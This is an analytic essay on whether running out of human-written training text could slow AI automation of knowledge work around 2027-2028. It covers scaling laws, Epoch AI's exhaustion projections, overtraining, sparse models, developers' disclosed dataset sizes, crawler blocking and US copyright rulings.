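# Will a shortage of training data limit the automation of knowledge work around 2027 to 2028?

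## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people have written. Developers have trained each generation on more of it, but the supply is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, projected when demand would catch up with supply, and its 2024 revision puts the median date at 2028. Some developers expect AI systems to automate a large part of office, professional and research work at about the same time. The claim is that this automation will stall if the text runs out first.

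### What a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The loss is the average prediction error, and compute is the total amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

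Predicting the next word can require other skills. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave two examples in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. A model needs some arithmetic to complete a sum, and it needs to keep track of who knows what to continue a story in which one character moves an object behind another's back.

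Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. The model learns to imitate good examples. It also goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. Developers build agents on these models, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with a browser, a terminal or office software.

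For this claim, automating knowledge work means doing whole tasks at a quality employers accept. An agent asked for the monthly budget report, for example, has to find the right files, work out which figures are current, operate the spreadsheet, notice that a total is off, trace the error and hand over something the manager will sign. Writing the text is only part of that task. Amodei drew the same distinction for software in February 2026, when he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that a model writing 90% of the lines of code is "a very weak criterion". A model doing 90% of the engineers' whole tasks, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, would be much further along, and a 90% fall in demand for engineers would be further still.

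### Why more compute has meant more text

The link between compute and text comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

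L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the original fitted values as A ≈ 406, a ≈ 0.34, B ≈ 411 and b ≈ 0.28. With this value of b, ten times as much text cuts B/D^b by a little under half. Another tenfold increase cuts the remainder by the same proportion, so the loss falls by less each time.

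Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so compute C is about 6ND. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Before 2022 most chose the larger model. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. In the loss formula, the size term is about 0.05 for Gopher and 0.08 for Chinchilla, while the data term is about 0.25 for Gopher and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's smaller size therefore added about 0.03 to the predicted loss, but its additional training data reduced it by about 0.09.

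"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6). A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times as much text, which is why building larger data centres uses up the supply of human writing.

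The rule has held up reasonably well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the original data and refitted the formula, which gave different constants but a result still consistent with about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers overtrain, using more tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. In Epoch AI's summary of its revised projection, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put Meta's Llama 3 70B at ten times the optimal ratio. Training at that ratio takes about three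 times as much text for the same compute, so developers can need much more text than the rule predicts.

Once the supply of text stops growing, the term B/D^b stops shrinking, and extra compute can only reduce the model-size term. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers who kept enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still get the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of normal scaling before a plateau. The alternative is to train on the same text again, which researchers now study as a training regime in its own right. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark that fixes the training text at a sample of 100 million tokens and leaves compute essentially unlimited, and it frames the open question as how to use compute after the text has run out.

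All of this concerns loss, and how loss relates to useful ability is much less clear. Amodei said in 2023 that developers could sometimes predict the average error to several significant figures, but could not predict when a model would learn to add or to write code. Willison (2024) quoted him calling scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain of them. So even if we forecast the loss in 2028 correctly, we would still not know whether an agent can do the budget report.

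### The four premises

For a data shortage to hold back knowledge-work automation around 2027 to 2028, four things have to be true together:

1. Training of the most capable models uses up the good human text around 2027 to 2028.
2. No substitute supplies learning signal at a comparable rate.
3. Agents at that date still fall short of automating most knowledge work.
4. What they lack is something that more data would have taught them.

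If the first condition does not hold, there would be no shortage of training data around 2027 to 2028. One might still come later, but until then developers would keep scaling as before.

The second condition can fail even if the text runs out on schedule. Villalobos and colleagues, whose projection most people cite for the shortage, conclude that developers will probably find ways to keep scaling in time. They consider the most likely solutions to be text written by models, learning from other kinds of data, and more efficient use of data. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic sees the same kind of steady improvement from RL that it saw from pretraining. If that improvement continues and extends to ordinary office tasks, running out of text would change what developers train on without slowing them much.

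The third premise is that training text will run out before knowledge work has been automated. In the same interview, Amodei expected models to handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years. He runs a company that sells such models, and software is unusually well suited to automation because a program can test the result. But if he is right, and other work follows quickly, the text would run out too late to limit automation.

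The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook. Agents could fall short in 2028 for reasons that no amount of text would fix. Amodei gives examples from large companies, where a new system has to get through legal review, security permissions and compliance checks before anybody can use it. Patel argued that slow adoption suggests the models still lack something, because employers hire people all the time even though hiring is slower and riskier than copying a model that already works. His objection seems fair, but it shows at most that the models lack some ability, not that a shortage of text is the cause. The cause could be the design of the network, or how training weights the text, and a developer with twice as much text would still have the same problem.

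All four premises must hold, so the claim can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the claim has a 41% chance. They are not quite independent, because agents are more likely to fall short if no substitute works, and this raises the joint probability somewhat. Refuting one premise does not show that automation will arrive on time, because something other than data may delay it.

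### Three meanings of "running out"

People who say that AI is running out of data can mean different things, and some of them seem to disagree only because they are talking about different subjects.

The simplest meaning of a data shortage is that developers have used all the text once. Elon Musk said so in a January 2025 interview, reported in Rogelberg (2025), *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*: "The cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training". He said this had happened "basically last year". The published figures do not support his statement if it is taken literally. Llama 3's training set, among the largest that developers had disclosed in 2024, had 15 trillion tokens, while Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web had around 510 trillion before any filtering for quality. Even if Musk had been right, the consequences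 would depend on how much a second pass through the text improves a model and on what else developers can train on.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this view at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet" (quoted in The Decoder). He called the situation "peak data" and compared data to fossil fuel. He predicted the end of pretraining in its present form, though people often cite the talk as a forecast that progress will stop. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he expected agents and synthetic data (training data that models produce) to come next. The talk therefore supports the first premise but offers little support for the second.

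A separate concern is that adding more text no longer improves models enough to be worthwhile, which could happen even with most of the web still unused. The scaling law already predicts diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in text reduces loss by less than the one before. The problem would be more serious if models improved less than the law predicts, or if lower loss stopped leading to better work. In 2023 Amodei described how the second could happen. Expert programming may depend on a few rare tokens, while the loss mostly reflects common ones, so training could keep reducing the average error while barely improving the model's predictions of those rare tokens. He did not expect this to happen. However, Sutskever told Reuters in late 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, which *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* treats as a major concession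 from a leading proponent of scaling. In February 2026 Amodei said the opposite, that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains", but he gave no figures, so outsiders have little to check the statement against.

The third meaning is that examples of particular skills are missing. The web has plenty of finished budget reports but far fewer records of someone making one, including the mistakes. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, reports the views of several people who worry about this. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, argues that much of what AI researchers know is in their heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings to begin with, and the first attempt to train on them would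 fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL tasks for AI developers, says that the supply of human experts limits how fast the company can work. Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of skilled people at work) in every field.

The reply to them is that AI may generalise to work for which it has little training data. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, points out that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that current AI requires, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible. He suggests that an AI that learned this way might need only a small sample of human work in each new field. Amodei notes that an early OpenAI model trained on a narrow body of fiction generalised poorly, while its successor, trained on a broad sample of the web, did much better. He expects RL to improve in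 the same way as the range of tasks widens. Human learning shows that the efficiency Davidson describes is possible, but it is weaker evidence that developers will achieve it by 2028.

I expect this third shortage to matter most for knowledge work, and it has little to do with the 2028 date. A web ten times the size might contain hardly any more recordings of accountants correcting their own mistakes. Someone who believes in this kind of data bottleneck can therefore reject the first premise, but they then need a new date and a new estimate of supply.

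### What developers have said about the odds

In 2023, Amodei estimated a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data, according to Villalobos and colleagues, who cite an interview by the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. In August of that year, he told Patel that on a naive view the field was not far from running out of data, but he guessed that data "will not be a blocker" and declined to explain why. In July 2025, he put the chance that models would stop improving within the next two years at 20 to 25%, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. The later figure covers a stop for any reason, including a lack of data or compute, so it does not show that his worry about data had doubled.

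OpenAI has been less specific. A spokesperson told Nature for a December 2024 feature that the company used public data, non-public data from partnerships, synthetic data and material from human trainers. Villalobos told Nature that he did not think anyone at the large companies was panicking, "or at least they don't e-mail me if they are".

By February 2026, Amodei's stated doubts had shifted to other obstacles. He gave a 90% chance that AI systems would reach the level of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed part of the remaining 10% to wars and other disruptions, and part to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

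## When will frontier training use up public human text?

Villalobos and colleagues arrived at the 2028 date by projecting the stock of usable human text on the public web and the amount of text used in the largest training runs, then finding the year in which the two meet. Epoch AI's web summary gives an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032 around the median. "Using up" the text here means that a single training run takes in the whole stock, once developers have filtered out the poor text and made a few passes through the rest. Developers can reuse that text in later runs but have no more of it to add.

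### How much text the web holds

Nobody can count the web's text directly, so Villalobos and colleagues began by estimating the size of Google's index. They measured how often 100 chosen words appear in a large sample of web pages and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

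The next step is multiplication. Pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, have about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

raw tokens = 250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, presumably because the paper's simulation draws each input from a range and some of the ranges are skewed. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the page count is uncertain.

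Two other estimates put rough lower and upper limits on this one. Common Crawl, which is only part of the indexed web, holds about 130 trillion tokens. The paper estimates that internet users have written 3,100 trillion tokens over the years, including on closed platforms. The sample could also contain too much English, but correcting for the lowest published estimate of the English share would raise the total by a factor of 2.25 at most.

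Much of this text is of little use for training. There is no standard measure of quality, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much text developers can discard before models get worse. In one experiment they cite, the best model was trained on 10% of the original crawl, and using the rest seemed to help no more than repeating the best 10%. They conclude that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on.

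The last adjustment increases the effective amount of text, because a model keeps learning from a second or third pass through the same data, though each pass adds less. In the experiments behind this adjustment, the estimated maximum gain was between 3 and 15 times the original dataset. The paper lowers the upper end to 5, because a factor of 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make.

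A hand calculation roughly reproduces the paper's figure of 400 trillion tokens. The geometric midpoint of the quality range is 20%, which leaves about 100 trillion tokens of unique text. The geometric midpoint of the repetition range is a little under 4, which raises the adjusted stock to about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It also describes the gain from repetition as 2 to 5 times, which gives about 320 trillion by the same method, so the two published figures may differ only in how they treat repetition. Either way, roughly three quarters of the adjusted stock is repeated text.

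The web also grows, but the paper puts that growth at between 0% and 10% a year, which makes little difference when training sets more than double every year.

### How fast training sets grow

To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training set sizes of around 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3. The largest sets at the time had around 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4 times a year, they would reach 400 trillion a little over four years later, in 2028.

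This trend can't continue forever, because someone has to pay for the compute to process the text. The paper therefore makes a second projection, which takes an earlier forecast of the compute used in each year's largest training run (C) and converts it into tokens (D) with the compute-optimal formula, D = √(20C/6).

The two projections stay close together until about 2030, so the choice between them matters little for earlier dates. After that, the compute-based projection slows down. The final forecast weights the two equally, although the paper says the historical trend "seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute scaling" and keeps it mainly to represent uncertainty.

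### Working out the date by hand

The compute-based projection is simple enough to repeat with newer figures. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run, as of September 2025, was 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The formula gives

D = √(20 × 5×10²⁶ / 6) ≈ 41 trillion tokens.

A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times larger, needs about 410 trillion. That is the whole adjusted stock in the paper's version.

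The date depends on how quickly training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 10,000-fold in the five years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about 6.3 times a year. At a slightly slower 5 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. Compute growing at that rate from Grok 4's level in July 2025 would reach the limit around the middle of 2028, or around the beginning of 2028 if the stock is 300 trillion tokens.

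The date isn't very sensitive to the size of the stock. When compute grows fivefold a year, the compute-optimal training set grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so a stock twice as large lasts only ten months longer. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. It later found that well-filtered web pages could beat books and scientific papers as training data, and that models could learn from the same text several times. Its estimate rose about thirtyfold, but because training sets grow so quickly, this pushed the forecast date only four years later.

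On this path, frontier training would use up the stock in the second half of 2026 if it contains 100 trillion tokens, the low end of the 90% interval, and in the middle of 2029 if it contains 1,000 trillion, the high end. A date well into the 2030s would therefore require slower growth in demand, since even a large error in the supply estimate would not delay it that long.

### Overtraining

These dates assume compute-optimal training, but many developers overtrain to make their models cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues model this as a choice of the size N and the training set D that bring in the most profit:

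profit = I(P − 2N) − 6ND

I is the number of tokens that customers buy, and P is the price per token, in units of compute. Running the model takes about 2N floating-point operations per token, and training it takes 6ND. Customers buy more tokens when the model is better or the price is lower. The developer splits a fixed amount of compute between training and running the model.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on how customers respond to price and quality. If a 1% price cut raises sales by only 1.1%, the best ratio is close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter. If the same cut raises sales by 2%, the best ratio is about five times that. If customers care still more about both price and quality, the best choice in the model is to overtrain by a factor of around 100 at 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has measured these responses well enough to choose between the cases, and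 the paper uses fivefold overtraining as a reasonable assumption.

Fivefold overtraining means 100 tokens per parameter, so the formula becomes D = √(100C/6), and a run needs a fifth of the compute to use the same amount of text. The paper puts the threshold at about 6×10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest run would reach in early 2027 if compute grows fivefold a year. This threshold fits the smaller stock of 300 trillion tokens. A stock of 400 trillion raises it to 9.6×10²⁷ FLOP and moves the date back a few months. Together with the compute-optimal case, these dates reproduce the claim's window of 2027 to 2028.

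More extreme overtraining would have used up the text already. Epoch AI calculated that hundredfold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2025. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 410 trillion tokens for a run of Grok 4's size at that level. Such extreme overtraining is unlikely to have happened at the frontier, because it takes much more compute to reach a given quality, so developers mostly do it with small models. Meta overtrained Llama 3 8B by close to 100 times but Llama 3 70B by only about 10. The profit model also leaves out the cost of gathering text, which would give developers a reason to overtrain less as good text became harder to find.

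### Sparse models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which was less common when the 20-to-1 rule appeared. Most layers in these models contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion, about 3%, for any one token. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, so a developer can train a very large model with much less compute than if every token used all of its parameters.

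Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, that this brings the limit closer. He relied on a January 2025 study that compared sparse models with dense ones, which use every parameter on every token. When one parameter in eight was active, the compute-optimal run used about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and when one in 32 was active, about six times as many. An intuitive reason is that each expert is trained on only a small share of the text.

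Nesov then replaced the starting ratio of 20 tokens per parameter with 40, which Meta had found to be best for its dense Llama 3 405B model. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240, so the formula becomes D = √(240C/6). A run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP, which he considered possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion, three and a half times the adjusted stock.

The direction of this argument seems right, but 240 is a rough number. It is the product of results from two separate studies with different training data, and Nesov himself says only that it may turn out to be optimal. Sparsity brings forward the date at which developers would like more text than exists, but the consequences are milder than that date suggests. Developers choose sparse models because they get a better model for the same compute, and they can get the extra text these models need while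 text is plentiful. If text ran short, they could activate a larger share of the parameters. They would then need less text, but would lose some of the compute advantage.

### What would push the date back

Slower growth in compute has the largest effect on the date. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that frontier training systems have been growing about 3.55-fold a year, well below the fivefold rate used above, and projects that growth will slow once funding can no longer increase. The table shows when the largest run would use 400 trillion tokens, assuming growth starts from 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025.

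| Yearly growth in pretraining compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter (fivefold overtraining) | 240 tokens per active parameter (sparse model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | mid-2028 | mid-2027 | late 2026 |
| 3.55 times | early 2029 | late 2027 | early 2027 |
| 2 times | early 2032 | late 2029 | mid-2028 |

Five of the nine dates fall in 2027 or 2028, and the other four range from 2026 to 2032. That range happens to match Epoch AI's 80% interval, but the table doesn't vary the size of the stock.

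The growth rate in the table is for pretraining alone, but developers now use part of their compute for RL, which doesn't require more web text. If half of a run's compute goes to RL, the compute-optimal training set shrinks by a factor of √2, which delays the compute-optimal date by about five months at fivefold annual growth. If nine tenths goes to RL, the delay is about 17 months, from mid-2028 to late 2029. The starting point could also be too high. If part of Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP went to RL, the compute-optimal training set for its pretraining would be smaller than 41 trillion tokens.

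A single date may also be the wrong way to think about when text runs out. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a reader objected that developers presumably use their best text first, so the next trillion tokens should be worth less than the last. Another replied that ordinary scaling laws leave out this effect because they assume that all the text comes from the same mixture. He added that dull text can still help, because a model that has read trillions of tokens still knows little about things that appear once in a hundred billion, and more text of almost any kind adds a few more examples of them. If both readers are right, as seems likely, models would start to gain less from additional text some time before the stock ran out, and there would be no noticeable change in the year when it did.

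### What developers have disclosed

The projection dates from 2024, so its estimate of demand can be compared with what developers have reported since. Meta said the training data for its 2025 Llama 4 models totaled more than 30 trillion tokens, over twice as much as for Llama 3, and included images and video. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives 40 trillion for the Scout version and 22 trillion for the larger Maverick, including public posts from Instagram and Facebook. *Slowdown After 2028* gives 36 trillion for Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

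Other Chinese developers report similar amounts. Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion tokens for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025). To train its successor, K2.5, the company added about 15 trillion more tokens of text and other media, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) reports 28.5 trillion. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) reports the highest figure, 48 trillion tokens for the smaller of two models. In the table below, the two columns before the source column are calculated from the reported figures.

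| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 17 | 2,350 | 4.1×10²⁴ | Microsoft |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 32 | 480 | 3.0×10²⁴ | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 | 40 | 710 | 6.8×10²⁴ | *GLM-5* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 | 13 | 2,460 | 2.5×10²⁴ | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 49 | 670 | 9.7×10²⁴ | *DeepSeek-V4* |
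| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 48 | 15 | 3,200 | 4.3×10²⁴ | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 42 | 710 | 7.6×10²⁴ | *MiMo-V2.6* |

These training sets are smaller than the historical trend predicted. The largest sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought them to roughly 90 to 130 trillion by October 2026. Instead, the largest disclosed size rose from 15 trillion to 48 trillion in two and a half years, or about 1.6 times a year. At that rate it would reach 400 trillion in 2031.

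Even 48 trillion overstates the amount of human writing. Xiaomi trained the model on text alone for only 26 trillion of those tokens, and added images, video and audio for the rest. The larger MiMo model had 27 trillion in its text stage, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives 27 trillion for an earlier model, so Xiaomi seems to have used about the same amount of text whatever the size of the model. Some developers also count text that models wrote. The Korean company SK Telecom reports 8.2 trillion tokens in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), including synthetic data, and says that it gave some kinds of text extra weight.

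Repetition makes the totals harder to compare. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, counts each piece of data once, however many times the model trains on it, but a developer's total may count every pass. Totals also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens with the developer's own tokenizer and says that other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. A 20% difference matters when ranking models of similar size, but it moves the exhaustion date by less than three months.

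The slow growth doesn't show that text is already scarce, because these developers had little reason to process 100 trillion tokens. All the runs in the table used less than 10²⁵ FLOP by this calculation, at least fifty times less than the estimate for Grok 4. Even at Nesov's high ratio of 240 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 20 trillion tokens, and most of these developers used more. However, there are some signs that they have to work harder for new text. GLM-5's developers built a classifier to find useful knowledge in web pages of medium and low quality, and their updated collection of code had only 28% more distinct tokens than the previous model's.

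The projection is about the largest training runs, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are behind most of those, do not disclose the size of the training sets for their leading models. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, about 13 trillion tokens each, from estimated compute and an assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta is more open, but Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave it no points on whether it disclosed its main public datasets, because Meta had published the totals without naming the sources.

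Judging by the open models, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may be far too low. The three largest by compute, from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu, all used around 700 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run with Grok 4's compute, 5×10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 240 trillion tokens, which is more than half of the adjusted stock. If compute grew fivefold a year, the requirement would have passed 400 trillion in early 2026. Closed developers probably use a lower ratio, since overtraining becomes more expensive as runs get larger. But a run the size of Grok 4's could plausibly use anywhere from 41 trillion to 240 trillion tokens of text, and outsiders cannot tell where in that range the largest models fall.

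## How much human writing can developers obtain?

The estimate of 300 to 400 trillion tokens covers text that a search engine can reach, which is different from the text a developer can use. Some site owners block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, and others sue or ask for payment. Developers can also look beyond the public web, to books, private messages and closed platforms. How far a change in supply moves the exhaustion date depends on how fast training sets grow:

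shift in years = ln(new stock ÷ old stock) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Halving or doubling the stock moves the date by nine or ten months if training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the historical rate. The shift is about 18 months if they grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, the recent rate for the largest disclosed training sets.

### Websites that block crawlers

A website lists its rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which can allow Google's search crawler but block OpenAI's. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited these files and the terms of service for about 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets in *Consent in Crisis*. They took the 2,000 domains with the most text in each dataset, nearly 4,000 in total after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 chosen at random. They used archived copies of the sites to track the rules monthly from January 2016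 to April 2024.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these datasets came from domains that fully blocked at least one of the AI organisations in the audit. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%, and among the largest domains it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that site owners could block separately. Terms of service place some restriction on the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens. Losing 7% of the stock would bring the exhaustion date forward by about a month, and losing 55% would bring it forward by 11 months.

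The actual loss is probably smaller for any one developer, because the audit counts a domain as restricted if it blocks even one organisation. In the sample of large domains from one dataset, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Robots.txt is also not legally enforceable, and most crawlers ignore terms of service. New blocks also don't erase the copies that developers already have.

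These figures are more than two years old, and blocking may have spread since. Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. If the higher rate continued until April 2028, about 23% would be restricted, and developers would still lose less than four months. The change in the kind of text available could matter more. News sites blocked crawlers most heavily, with nearly 45% of their tokens restricted in the large-domain sample, so a developer who respected the rules would train on less journalism and discussion and on more company pages and online shops.

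### What US courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the work.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its Claude models on books. He also accepted the company's practice of buying print books, cutting them up and scanning them, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library". The law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) adds that he did not decide whether pirating a book to train on it could be fair use.

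Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion before a trial at which damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (The Indian Express). *Judge approves Anthropic's record-breaking $1.5 billion settlement for AI copyright lawsuit* (Moon, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 480,000 works.

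Other judges have been less favourable to developers. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training "in many circumstances" would not be fair use, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries of court opinions from its competitor Thomson Reuters. The court distinguished the tool, which only returned passages from existing opinions, from systems that write new text. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* concludes that the main question about generative AI remains open.

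Much of the disagreement is about lost licence fees. The Third Circuit counted damage to a developing market for training data as a harm to Thomson Reuters, but both California judges had rejected that kind of harm. Chhabria objected that the argument is circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence in the first place. The law firm Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the rulings can be reconciled because lost fees may count only where the judge finds that training did not give the work a substantially new purpose.

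The largest open case combines suits by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. As of November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that AI training is generally fair use (Boursorama, *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé par le ministère*). The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief that robust licensing markets for training already exist. In a separate case on 4 December, another appeals court revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

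### What a loss in court would cost

The works in these lawsuits are a tiny part of the stock. Even if each of the 10.8 million works were as long as a typical book, they would total about 1.5 trillion tokens. The legal precedent matters far more than the works themselves, because most text on the web belongs to someone.

A developer that lost a copyright case might be able to pay and continue training. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics while the music publishers' case continued. She reasoned that if other developers were buying licences, money could compensate the publishers for any harm to the licensing market. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* lists News Corp, the Financial Times and Shutterstock among the companies that have made deals with OpenAI. But some owners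 want more than money. The owners of 274 Elvis Presley songs sued Anthropic in October 2026. According to Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026), they asked the court to order the destruction of unauthorised copies, including any retained in the model's parameters.

The authors' settlement gives a rough idea of what developers could have to pay for text. A sample of 301 books in the paper by Villalobos and colleagues averaged about 590,000 characters each, or 140,000 tokens, so the settlement's $3,000 a book is about 2 cents a token. The roughly 100 trillion tokens of good, unique web text would cost $2 trillion at that price, and $2 billion at a thousandth of it, which is not much more than the settlement. An ordinary licence for a web page should be far cheaper than the settlement price, which reflects the risk of damages for piracy. But developers would also have to find and bargain with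 millions of owners.

If they could not do so, and a ruling put 90% of the stock out of reach, the exhaustion date would come 2.6 years earlier. Counted back from 2028, that date has already passed. I think such a ruling is unlikely, given the two California decisions and the possibility of licensing, but a loss in court could move the date by years, while websites blocking crawlers probably can't.

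### Books, posts and private messages

Books would add only modestly to the supply of text. If the 7 million pirated copies in Anthropic's library were all different and of average length, they would hold about 1 trillion tokens. A developer that bought and scanned 100 million different books would get 14 trillion. Even if every page were good enough to train on, this would add 14% to the good web text and delay exhaustion by about two months.

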